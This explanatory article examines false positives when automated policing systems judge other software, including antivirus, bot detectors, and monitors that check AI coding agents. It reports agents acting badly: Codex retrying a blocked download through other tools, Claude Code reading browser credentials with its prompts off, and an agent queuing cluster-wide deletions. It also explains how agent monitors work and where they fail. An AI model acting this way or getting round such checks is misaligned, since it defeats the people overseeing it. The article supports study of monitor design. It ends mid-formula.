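# False positives when automated systems police other automated systems

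## How one automated system polices another

A policing system is an automated system that judges other automated systems and can block, pause, remove or disable them. Antivirus engines are the most familiar example. Others include payment-fraud filters, bot detectors that turn automated visitors away from websites, and guardrails, which are the filters and trained refusals that stop an AI model from answering or acting. The policed system is the program, bot, account or AI agent being judged. An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment account. A false positive occurs when a policing system stops something legitimate.

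People take little part in most of these decisions because there are too many of them and people are not very good at making them. Since August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has by default used an automated check on individual and team plans to allow or block risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to care because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but these limitations are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

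### The five stages

Nearly all policing systems, whatever they examine, go through the same stages: observe, score, compare with a threshold, act, review. *What happens when Microsoft Defender flags your software* describes a harmless program that went through all five. Its author, Roderick MacKenzie, is an engineer at Durham University who maintains a scientific simulation package by himself and gives it away. For over a decade he offered it as an unsigned program in a ZIP file, and Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software in Windows, did not flag it. Then he signed it by attaching a cryptographic certificate that names the publisher. A commercial certificate would have cost more each year than hosting the whole project, so he made his own. Within minutes of the upload, his browser reported that the file contained a virus. MacKenzie worked out what happened at Microsoft from the outside,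 so parts of his explanation are informed guesswork.

Defender began by collecting facts about the new file. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software can send the company's cloud service hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents), the file's name and size, its signer, the process that launched it, the addresses it contacts and the system functions it calls. If this information is not enough to classify the file, the service can request the file itself and run it in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage. According to MacKenzie, the sandbox run covers only a program's first moments, when his program was copying a large set of data files. The way the file was distributed probably counted too. A site that had served unsigned files for years had begun to serve self-signed ones, and new versions followed within minutes of each other.

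The score is a number or category that sums up the observations. Here the program's good history did not count, because any change to a file changes its hash, and the new hash had no record. The self-signed certificate may also have worsened the score. MacKenzie concluded that Windows treats a self-signed file as less trustworthy than an unsigned one. Microsoft's *SmartScreen reputation*, which describes the Windows component that warns about unfamiliar downloads, lists the same warning for both. But MacKenzie had received a virus verdict, not a SmartScreen warning, so the two accounts need not conflict.

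Microsoft has not published the score his program received or the threshold it crossed. It has published both figures for the ransomware Bad Rabbit, which spread in October 2017. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how a user in St Petersburg downloaded the ransomware disguised as a Flash update. A classifier put the probability that the file was malware at 81.6%. Defender's cloud service let it run because the default threshold for blocking was 90%, set high to avoid blocking legitimate programs. Fourteen minutes later, after nine people had been infected, the results of a sandbox run raised the score to 90.7%, and the service blocked the file for the tenth customer. Administrators could choose a lower threshold, which might have protected the first victim but would also have blocked any harmless program with a score in the eighties.

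Above the threshold, Defender can hold a file until the verdict arrives. Microsoft's list of automatic actions also includes quarantining the file, killing a running process, stopping a service and disabling a driver. Defender blocked MacKenzie's software, and when he restored old releases that had been safe for years, it blocked those too. It seemed to treat the whole site as suspicious, and reports of blocked copies came from as far away as Japan. He kept uploading attempted fixes, which made him look more like someone trying to evade detection.

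Review can correct a wrong verdict. One of MacKenzie's old, much-downloaded releases stopped triggering the virus warning after about an hour. He supposes that Microsoft's sandbox had run one of his files and found nothing. He left the site untouched for more than six weeks, then uploaded a new unsigned build, which went through. Developers can also send a file to Microsoft's analysts, who give priority to widespread files and enterprise customers, and administrators can undo most automatic actions. SmartScreen has no manual review for consumer machines, so a file there can earn a reputation only through downloads. MacKenzie has since rearranged his program to do as little as possible at startup, a sensible precaution that a malware author could also take.

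### Ways of scoring

A signature is a pattern taken from known bad code, such as the hash of a whole file or a distinctive sequence of bytes. Signature matching, which LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system* describes as recognising bad patterns, is fast and takes little computation, but it misses code that nobody has catalogued. Once Defender's cloud service had identified Bad Rabbit as malware, it could block the file by its hash alone. Eric Lawrence, who works on Defender, explains in text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) that a pattern that is too broad flags harmless files along with harmful ones until the vendor narrows it.

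Behaviour rules flag programs for what they do, such as injecting themselves into another process or switching off logging, rather than for the code they contain. They can catch new malware that behaves like earlier malware. But whoever writes a rule has to guess what legitimate programs never do, which is hard because legitimate programs do so many different things.

Anomaly detection models normal behavior and flags departures from it. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI agents in *AgentGuardian*. They recorded 60 ordinary runs of each of two agent applications and used them to derive the permitted inputs, the permitted order of tool calls, and limits on length and duration. One resulting policy let a research agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, because that was when it had read them during the recording, so a legitimate request at 21:00 would violate the policy.

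A reputation score depends on how many people have run this exact file without trouble and on who signed it. Under SmartScreen, an unsigned program starts from zero with every new version, and Microsoft says that building a reputation can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installs. As text/plain points out, a low score means "unknown", not "malicious", but the difference may not be obvious to a user whose download is blocked.

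Trained classifiers are statistical models that learn from labelled examples of clean and malicious files. Microsoft's 2017 models used thousands of features per file, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and some returned a probability that the file was malicious. Nobody writes down the rule such a model applies, so it is hard to tell a developer why a file scored 81.6%.

The newest method is to give an AI model a written policy and a record of what the policed system did, and ask it for a verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such judge, which has more than twenty default block rules. It first runs a quick yes-or-no filter, told to err towards blocking, and then reasons more slowly about whatever the filter flagged. Microsoft's Project Ire, a prototype, uses AI to examine software files. Microsoft Research's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*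 reports that, in a test on Windows drivers, the prototype caught 83% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones.

Most large products combine several of these, with the cheap methods first and the expensive ones only for cases that remain unclear.

### Right and wrong verdicts, counted

A verdict can turn out in four ways. If the policed system is harmful, flagging it is a true positive and letting it through is a false negative, or miss. If it is legitimate, flagging it is a false positive and letting it through is a true negative. Abaev and colleagues tested their agent monitor on 20 runs that violated policy and 80 benign ones, with these results:

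| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Benign runs | 8 (false positives) | 66 (true negatives) | 74 |
| Benign requests, but the agent's model went wrong | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose a policing system reviews 100 cases, 20 of them harmful, and flags 18 harmful cases and 8 legitimate ones. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases it flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses, 2 of 20, also 10%. Some papers instead give recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, which is 90%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, 20%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 18 of 26, or 69%.

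The bottom row of the table covers six runs in which the user asked for something ordinary, but the agent's underlying model invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. Abaev and colleagues do not count these as false positives, since the agent really was misbehaving. A user who made a proper request and got nothing might disagree. Counting the six would raise the false positive rate to 17.5% and lower precision to 56%. Half of the eight acknowledged false positives were merely cases with unusually long inputs or processing times. The test is so small that one more miss would raise the false negative rate by five points, so it is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

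People often confuse the false positive rate with precision, which is the share of a tool's alarms that are correct. *SkillGate* (2026) compared scanners for skill files, the instruction files that coding agents load for particular tasks. One scanner wrongly flagged 11 of 1,500 benign files, a false positive rate of 0.73%. But it flagged only 38 files in total, so 29% of its alarms were false. Precision also falls as harmful files become rarer, even if the tool's error rates stay the same.

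A scanner can have a low false positive rate simply because it seldom flags anything. *MalTool* (2026) ran several scanners over the same set of benign tools for AI agents. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, flagged none of them, which the paper attributes to caution. Two other scanners flagged between 30% and over half of the tools in most categories. Such figures depend on knowing which tools really are benign, so two of the paper's authors read the code and descriptions of 200 flagged tools. They found nothing explicitly malicious.

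### Four kinds of false positive

Some false positives are cases of mistaken identity. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) sorted the errors of a malware detector with a false positive rate of 1.6%. The detector flagged harmless programs with encryption or compression routines because they resembled malware that compresses itself to hide, and network-diagnostic tools because they resembled the code malware uses to contact its controllers. Defender's link filter for Office 365 made a cruder mistake on 2 September 2026, when it blocked genuine Google Search links for about seven and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*.

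Errors about intent are harder to fix, because the policing system has recorded the act correctly and misjudged only its purpose. A camera app needs the camera, and an internet phone app needs the microphone and the network, but spyware needs them too. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) put borderline Android apps through automated analysis, which cleared only 32% of the benign ones. The figure was 22% when a person operated the apps during the analysis, so a fuller view of their behaviour did not help. These were hard cases, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary apps. Security software has the same difficulty judging coding agents that run shell commands.

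A system can be judged guilty by association when it has done nothing suspicious itself but shares an address, host, certificate or library with something harmful. Many internet providers place hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind a single IP address, especially in Africa and parts of Asia. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied such addresses at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. On average, 7% of requests from shared addresses looked automated, against 13.1% from other addresses, yet Cloudflare's customers throttled the shared addresses three times as often. Similarly, text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024) warns that a certificate loses all its good reputation if it was used to sign one offending app, and other programs may depend on that certificate.

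Some detections are factually correct but apply a disputed rule. WinRing0 is a driver, a low-level component that lets monitoring programs control fans and lights. It has a published security flaw, and Defender flags it. Microsoft says the "detection is valid" but lists about a dozen legitimate tools that it may affect. TechSpot's *Windows Defender misidentifies key driver* called the same detection a false alarm and reported fans running at high speed after Defender quarantined the software that controlled them. The dispute is over whether Defender should stop a program that is not malware because it includes a vulnerable part, which makes this a case of guilt by association as well.

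Lawrence would call some such cases disagreements between the user and the company rather than false positives, as when an employer bans the text editor Notepad++ from its computers and Defender enforces the ban. That seems right for a company's own machines. But if a policing system is measured against its own rules, its false positive statistics will never include these cases, however many people object to the rule.

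### When the policed party is a machine

Most of the above would also apply to a guard checking people at a door, but machines differ from people first in speed and number. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs in progress. The automated check stopped it beforehand; a review the next morning would have been too late. The policing system therefore often has to decide in advance, quickly and with little evidence. Its mistakes also multiply, since a verdict on one file's hash applies to every copy of that file.

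An ordinary program cannot dispute a detection, so its owner has to, and the owner may lack the means. In a November 2026 forum post, *Official route to request Defender detection review*, a developer described two newly compiled programs that Microsoft Defender had quarantined as a trojan. Microsoft's review portal required a sample of the file, but the developer did not want to restore the quarantined files or weaken the protection to get one. The developer also could not be sure that Defender was wrong.

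AI agents can explain their actions, but the system checking them may never receive the explanation. Claude Code's automated check works from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out everything the agent wrote in its own defence, including valid reasons, so that the agent's arguments cannot lead the check to a bad decision. The blocked agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, and can look for another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the matter goes to a human. Anthropic argues that this makes false positives tolerable, since each usually requires only one retry. If the job is running unattended, the software ends the process at the same limit.

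This harms the program's owner and users, not the program itself. MacKenzie, the owner, held back new releases for six weeks, and researchers who had only tried to download his software were also affected.

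## Why legitimate software and AI agents look like attackers

Endpoint detection software watches what programs do on a computer and can block them. It can record that a program read a password store, or downloaded a file and ran it, but it has to infer why. Few actions are unique to attackers, because an operating system offers the same services to every program. Cohen (1984) had already noted this problem with viruses, writing in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that the services a virus requests "are legitimate in legitimate uses". Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, described a useful virus. With the user's permission, it compresses another program to save disk space and attaches a copy of itself, which unpacks that program whenever someone runs it. It spreads from program to program just as a destructive virus does.

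Watching how programs behave worked reasonably well because some actions were rare outside attacks. For example, few legitimate programs other than the browser had reason to decrypt its saved passwords. Coding agents now do this and similar things during ordinary work.

### What coding agents set off

In July 2026 the security company Sophos published *When AI agents look like attackers*, which covers the rules in its Windows product that fired during a week in June on activity started by coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Of the hits on rules that block an action, 56.2% concerned credential access, meaning attempts to reach stored passwords and keys, and 28.8% concerned execution, meaning code run in ways that attackers favour. Another 4.1% came from rules that stopped agents from running little-known programs, none of which appeared malicious.

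Sophos counted machines, so an agent that repeated an action forty times on one computer counted the same as an agent that did it once. It published shares but no totals. The shares fit machine counts that add up to only 73, with 41 for credential access and 21 for execution, but they also fit larger totals. Sophos also didn't report how many machines ran agents without trouble, so the percentages show how blocks were divided among categories, not how often agents get blocked.

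In one case, Codex was trying to install Python. It ran certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also download files, to fetch the genuine installer from python.org. Sophos blocked the command because intruders often use certutil to download their own tools, since it is already on every Windows machine. A second later Codex tried again, saving the file to a different place, and Sophos blocked that too. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool that can download files, and a different rule blocked that.

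A simple script that fails stops or repeats the same failure, while an intruder at a keyboard tries something else. Sophos uses this switching to distinguish an active adversary from a "dumb script", but benign agents now routinely do it too. The first block, a false positive, therefore led the agent to act in ways that looked more like an attack, much as MacKenzie's attempted fixes did with Defender. This also complicates Anthropic's argument that a false positive in Claude Code is tolerable because it usually requires only one retry. Endpoint detection on the same computer may mistake that retry for an intruder changing tools.

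Sophos considers some of these blocks correct. The rule behind 42.6% of the credential-access hits fires when a process uses a Windows encryption service to decrypt the browser's stored credentials. GStack, a popular pack of skills for coding agents, triggered it because its browsing skill runs a short PowerShell command that decrypts browser data so that the agent can operate a browser session. Sophos calls this "almost certainly benign" but adds that "the rule is right to fire". A password thief could run the same command, which the rule exists to block, and the decrypted passwords are equally exposed whoever runs it.

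Other cases were less clear even to Sophos. Claude Code, running with its permission prompts switched off, closed the user's browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's credential stores, and listed the credentials Windows had saved. Sophos says the listing alone would have been enough to get an analyst on a call. Cursor wrote a script to the Windows startup folder. The file name suggested an application called EZConvert, but Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose without its contents.

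According to The Hacker News (2026), Sophos proposes treating the two large groups of rules differently. Security teams can usually narrow the execution rules to ignore a known agent working in its own folder or downloading from a reputable site, but Sophos advises them to leave the credential rules unchanged. This seems sensible, but exempting everything that Claude Code starts would also exempt what it does after being hijacked, because its name and signature would stay the same. The Hacker News notes that the same actions now come from benign agents, agents that attackers run themselves, and agents hijacked with poisoned inputs.

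### How many of the alarms are false

Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, examined a much larger set of alerts for Intezer, a company that investigates security alerts automatically. Of about 16.9 million alerts from its customers, some 73,000, or 0.43%, involved AI tools or agents. Their number grew by 685% between February and June 2026, which is nearly eightfold. She sorted them by what had actually happened:

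| Label | Meaning | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a detection written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk | A real exposure, but no compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or attacker operation | 0.02% | 15 |

The real attacks were mostly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none was a compromise caused by a customer's own agent. The labels are not clear-cut, though. Fishbein's examples of real attacks include a session in which Cursor, probably while debugging, copied a process's memory to a file using a technique also used to steal passwords.

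Some false positives came from software that had done nothing unusual. The genuine, validly signed installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop application triggered a detection named "Ransomware Operations detected" at several customers. Like the installers of many desktop applications, it unpacks an updater into a temporary folder, and the updater installs the application and then replaces itself. In another case, Codex started a PowerShell command that looked for a free port on the user's own machine, launched a Python script from the project folder and saved its output to log files. The command triggered a detection for a possible reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider controls a computer.

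Across the noisiest detections, between 77% and 99% of the AI-related alerts were benign. The exception was a detection for ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades people to paste a harmful command into their own computer. Only 37% of its alerts were benign. But Fishbein traces the rest to coding agents that developers had launched with permission prompts disabled, so even this detection had mostly not found the attack it was named after. These figures depend a good deal on whether the rules count an unsafe but innocent act as harmful. Fishbein identifies launches with disabled prompts as the main risk, but they are also the largest single source of what she calls false positives.

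Intezer's automated triage also assessed the same alerts. It rated 79.8% of them benign, closed 81.7% without showing them to anyone and sent 5.4% to a human analyst. If 94.1% of the alerts were noise, at least 14% were legitimate activity that the triage had rated suspicious or malicious, so it removed most of the original false positives but kept some.

Intezer defined the "noise" label and its staff applied it. Intezer sells automatic triage, so it benefits from a finding that most alerts waste analysts' time. Sophos also sells security products and has an interest in showing that its rules work as designed. One detection at one customer produced 55% of all the alerts that the triage rated critical, and it was triggered by a coding agent setting up its working environment. Neither study includes undetected attacks, and a hijacked agent whose work looked ordinary might be among the 68,700.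 Still, only very large labelling errors would reduce the 94% to a minority.

These figures are shares of alerts, so they reflect precision, which tends to be low when real attacks are this rare. Calculating a false positive rate would require a count of everything agents did without setting off an alert.

### When the evidence fits both readings

With more time and data than an endpoint rule has, an investigator can often tell an AI agent from an intruder. In the spring of 2026, the security company Huntress investigated a Linux machine where both an agent and an intruder had been active. Huntress' *Codex Red* begins with the machine's developer complaining to Codex, the agent, that the fans were loud. The cause was an intruder's hidden cryptocurrency miner. Codex suggested slowing the processor, which quieted the fans, and the developer considered the matter resolved.

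When the developer later installed Huntress's software, it raised alerts on both Codex and the intruders. One alert came from a command Codex used to check whether the developer's web application was responding. An intruder looking for services on the machine might have sent the same request, and Codex had put it in a long one-line command that suppressed error messages, as intruders tend to do. Meanwhile, a real intruder's script was trying five ways to download its next component, one after another, until one worked. Codex had done the same with the Python installer, though the intruder's script had more alternatives prepared. Codex eventually killed a mining program, and the intruders' software also killed rival miners every 45 seconds.

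Huntress analysts distinguished legitimate activity from an attack by reading the Codex session logs and matching their timestamps to the commands. The logs included the developer's request, which was missing from the commands. Endpoint rules that must block within a second don't normally have access to these logs, and an attacker who controls the agent could also write a plausible request.

Even a full reconstruction of events sometimes doesn't show whether activity was legitimate. Elastic, another security company, examined a Claude Code session on a Mac on 23 July 2026. The session repeatedly contacted a login page at a temporary public address until it responded, sent a user name and password, and collected spending figures. It then opened a tunnel that made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed background programs to restore the connection after a restart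 and check it every minute. A developer may have wanted to view a private dashboard from elsewhere and let the agent arrange it, or somebody may have been establishing remote access to the machine. Elastic's analysts did not decide which, and they advise keeping such alerts at high severity and recording both explanations, since the laptop was open to the internet either way.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, state the underlying problem formally. They describe a running program p by a pair,

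x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)),

where β(p) is its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and ι(p) is its identity, meaning which software it is and which remote services it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that looks only at behaviour must then return f(a) = f(b). If one twin ought to be flagged and the other not, the detector gets exactly one of them wrong, and no adjustment of the threshold will help.

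Canale and Soulis were looking for AI agents that a company had not approved, so a false positive in their study was ordinary automation mistaken for an agent. They built 12 synthetic agents and compared them with harmless programs, including twins that ran the same script but contacted a non-AI service. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs. They tested on a single workstation and accept that finer behavioural evidence, such as the timing of an AI model's answers, might separate real agents from real automation.

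The argument also applies to attackers, but identity helps only when it differs between legitimate activity and an attack. It would have settled the case of the Python installer, since python.org is the right place to get Python. Identity was not enough in the Mac session, where Elastic knew which agent was running and which tunnel services it used, but could not tell on whose behalf it was acting.

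### Rules that outlive the software they were written for

Detectors also get worse without anyone changing them, because the cases they process stop resembling those they were built on. This is called concept drift, and attackers cause much of it by altering their programs to avoid detection. *Trident (2026)* explains that a classifier trained at one moment therefore degrades. The usual remedy, having experts label new samples and then retraining the classifier, works but is slow and expensive.

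Legitimate software changes too. *ADAPT (2025)*, a paper on malware classifiers, distinguishes covariate shift, in which some features become more or less common (a change in p(x)), from concept shift, in which the probability that a case with features x is harmful changes (a change in p(y|x)). It links covariate shift to new functions in benign programs and concept shift mainly to evolving malware. Coding agents do not fit this division because they are benign but cause concept shift. Some commands that used to come almost entirely from intruders now also come from agents on developers' machines.

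More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to detect malicious PowerShell commands that were mildly disguised by a particular way of formatting text. Coding agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting for harmless reasons, and this triggers the rule. Suppose such a rule once caught ten intruders a month and nobody else, and now catches the same ten intruders and ninety agents. Nine in ten alarms would now be false, even though neither the rule nor the intruders had changed. Sophos has already narrowed its rule, and says the overall shift "is not large yet".

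To narrow rules or retrain classifiers, someone must know which of the new cases are harmless. This is easy for an installer from python.org, but specialists with several days of records could not tell whether the session on the Mac was harmless. Agents also make an older sign of compromise less reliable. As Fishbein points out, computer activity that the user knew nothing about used to suggest strongly that an attacker had taken over. Now the analyst must first find out whether an agent did it. She recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment with limited access, partly because this keeps their actions distinct from the user's.

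### What Cohen proved

Better evidence and more current rules reduce errors but cannot eliminate them. Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. He proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus.

The proof supposes that a perfect detector D exists. D takes any program and answers "virus" or "not a virus". Now somebody writes a program, CV, that contains a copy of D and does the following:

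1. It runs D on CV, that is, on itself.
2. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.
3. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing harmful and ends.

If the detector D labels the program CV a virus, CV infects nothing and the verdict is a false positive, but if D labels it "not a virus", CV infects something and the verdict is a miss. A detector that never returns a verdict also fails, so no perfect detector can exist.

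Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* derives the same result from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question in every case. Evans takes any program P, redirects its file changes to temporary copies so that P itself can infect nothing, and adds an infection at the end. The combined program is a virus exactly if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do, so narrowing or widening the definition of "harmful" would not make perfect detection possible.

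The limit causes false positives when a policing system admits only what it has certified as safe. Running a program will eventually reveal a harmful act if there is one, but a program that has behaved well for a year may still do harm tomorrow. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program (2026)* applies this line of theory to the gatekeeping of AI agents. As its title indicates, any finite set of rules leaves some safe programs uncertified, and a system that requires certification will reject them.

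Useful detection is still possible. The proof guarantees at least one program that a given detector gets wrong, but that program may be one nobody would ever run. As Evans notes, a detector could still be right nearly all the time. A detector that flagged everything would miss no viruses, and one that flagged nothing would raise no false alarms, but neither would be useful. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, one could in principle simulate a program through every possible state, but even a tiny computer has more states than there are atoms in the known universe. Cohen also showed that any particular virus is detectable. His example virus began with the line 1234567, so a check for that line would find it until its author changed the line.

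Cohen and Evans disagree about whether watching a program as it runs escapes the limit. Cohen argued that it does not, because a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input, which someone would again have to judge by appearance. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that interrupts harmful actions could not be perfect, provided somebody can define those actions precisely without also forbidding useful ones. The cases of 2026 suggest that defining them is the harder part. Sophos knew exactly what the GStack command did, and the dispute was over whether the command should do it. The theorem limits the prediction of what programs will do, but even a detector that could predict every action of every program would have faced the same choice about whether to allow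 the command.

Cohen's practical advice was to accept both false positives and false negatives and to look for events that are rare in normal use, since these carry the most information. He said the method is useful only if other programs seldom use the services that viruses use, a condition that coding agents have made harder to meet.

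## Base rates, error costs and where to set the threshold

No detector can be perfect, so its operator has to choose how to balance false positives against misses. The right balance depends on how rare harm is and how much damage each kind of error does, neither of which can be learned from the detector's accuracy in tests.

### What a flag is worth when harm is rare

Suppose a company's customers run a million AI agent sessions, 100 of them harmful, and a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks every session. It flags 99 of the 100 harmful sessions and 1% of the 999,900 legitimate ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,098 flagged sessions, 99 are harmful, a precision of 0.98%. Someone who knew only that the detector was "99% accurate" would probably have guessed that about 99% of the flagged sessions were harmful.

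This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in. Here the hypothesis is that a session is harmful, and the evidence is a flag. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. A share b × r of all sessions is both harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f is legitimate and flagged, so

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

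Better recall would hardly help. Even a detector that caught all 100 harmful sessions would have a precision of only 0.99%. The false positive rate matters far more:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.98% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

The detector wrongly flags about one legitimate session in 100. For half its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000. This makes Intezer's finding that real attacks made up 0.02% of its alerts about AI tools less surprising.

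The theorem is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds of harm after a flag = odds before × (r / f).

Before the flag, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by the ratio r / f, which is 99, gives odds of 1 to 101 after the flag. The flag makes harm about a hundred times more likely, but harm is still very unlikely.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. His first example was a patient who tests positive, on a 99% accurate test, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 (the same figures as above). He then imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would make 20 of those records suspicious. A detector with a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would have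 a precision of 66% with perfect recall and 58% with 70% recall. But at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day against two real ones, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

Axelsson assumed that one security officer, who probably had other duties, would read the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He compared his requirement with published tests of detectors and found that several had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The anomaly detectors did worst, while a few other systems came close to meeting the requirement.

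He acknowledged that he had assumed the base rates rather than measured them. He also chose to count every ten log records as one event. One false alarm per 100,000 such events means one a day at his site, while one per 100,000 users would mean almost none. A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the detector counts as one case.

In Axelsson's setting, a false alarm wastes an officer's time. If a policing system acts on its own verdicts, each of the 9,999 false alarms interrupts a session, and the people who run the detector may never notice.

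### Counting bots with Botometer

Botometer, a free service from Indiana University, scored Twitter accounts between 0 and 1 according to how much they resembled automated ones. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) reports about 251 million queries on 99 million accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. Many researchers used the scores to estimate how many bots took part in a debate. They picked a threshold and called every account above it a bot, which produced a false positive whenever a person's account scored above the threshold.

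Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, collecting their scores every day for three months in 2019. The humans included members of the German parliament and the US Congress, and the bots included several hundred that openly described themselves as bots. More accounts of both kinds came from Botometer's makers. These accounts should have been easy to classify, and a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human about 85% of the time.

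That statistic stays the same however rare bots are, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also resampled their accounts to match an earlier estimate that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. At 0.76, a strict threshold that a study of German politics had used, humans made up 41% of the flagged accounts, and about 80% of the bots were missed. When the only humans in the sample were German politicians, they made up 76% of the flagged accounts, and about 90% of the bots were missed.

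The false positive rates behind these results were not very high, working out to roughly 2.5% for the full sample and 5.6% for the one with German politicians. If 5% of accounts had been bots, the same detector at the same threshold would have produced a list that was about 70% human. A researcher who used it to count bots in the full sample would have reported that about 5% of accounts were bots, a third of the true figure, because at this strict threshold the bots it missed far outnumbered the humans it wrongly flagged.

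Botometer's makers suggested that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found one who had set up her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter automatically. Most of the others had been inactive. An account's classification also depended partly on the day it was scored. During the three months, 27% of the self-described bots and 7% of the German politicians scored above 0.76 at some times and below it at others.

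Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, repeated the study of German politics that had used a Botometer threshold of 0.76. That study had reported that 9.9% of the parties' Twitter followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019, they got 51.8% with the same threshold and 67% with the more common threshold of 0.5. They then inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, spread evenly across the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had posted only one tweet, and Botometer gave any such account a score near the maximum.

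Gallwitz and Kreil also examined a study of tweets about vaccines, using data shared by its lead author. Botometer had flagged about 198,000 of the 5.1 million accounts in the study. Gallwitz and Kreil checked 121 of the flagged accounts and judged that five were automated, none of them malicious. The rest included a paediatric nurse in New York and a former director at the World Health Organization.

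They also objected on theoretical grounds that anyone who picks a threshold for the score is in effect assuming a base rate, which is what these studies were trying to measure. Botometer calculated its main score on the assumption that about half of all accounts were bots, so a score of 0.76 meant a probability of about 76% that the account was a bot. By Bayes' theorem, the same score means a probability of 36% if only 15% of accounts are bots, and 3% if only 1% are.

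Gallwitz and Kreil's evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that they had yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. They examined only flagged accounts, so they could not have found any bots that Botometer missed, and a bot that wrote convincingly enough would have passed their inspection as a person. Eleven more accounts in their vaccine sample had disappeared before they could look, and platforms do delete bots. Their evidence about false positives is much stronger, and other researchers have found the same thing. The French study *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) checked by hand 272 accounts with scores above 0.4 and suspected only 11 of being bots.

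Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that the tests were too easy, which explains how a tool could do so well in them and so badly in use. In one popular dataset, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from a project on natural disasters, and all of them had tweeted the word "earthquake". Detectors trained on one dataset did poorly on others, so neither their recall nor their false positive rate carried over to new accounts.

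The scores did contain some information. Elmas found that accounts which many different people had looked up tended to have higher bot scores, and that Twitter was more likely to suspend them. Researchers conventionally treat only scores near 0 or 1 as clear, and Elmas used cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.8. The guide *Social Bots* (2023) recommends trying several thresholds when a study needs a yes-or-no answer, and labelling a sample of accounts from the debate being studied when it needs high accuracy. Botometer stopped scoring live accounts in mid-2023 as Twitter restricted access to its data, and Botometer's successor provides only past scores.

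### Two hundred checks in a row

Botometer gave each account one score at a time, but a guardrail on an AI agent may judge every action the agent takes. Suppose it wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate actions. If the errors are independent, a legitimate agent that takes 200 actions gets through without a block with probability 0.995^200, or 37%. The guardrail stops it at least once 63% of the time. In general, for n actions and a false positive rate of f per action, the probability is

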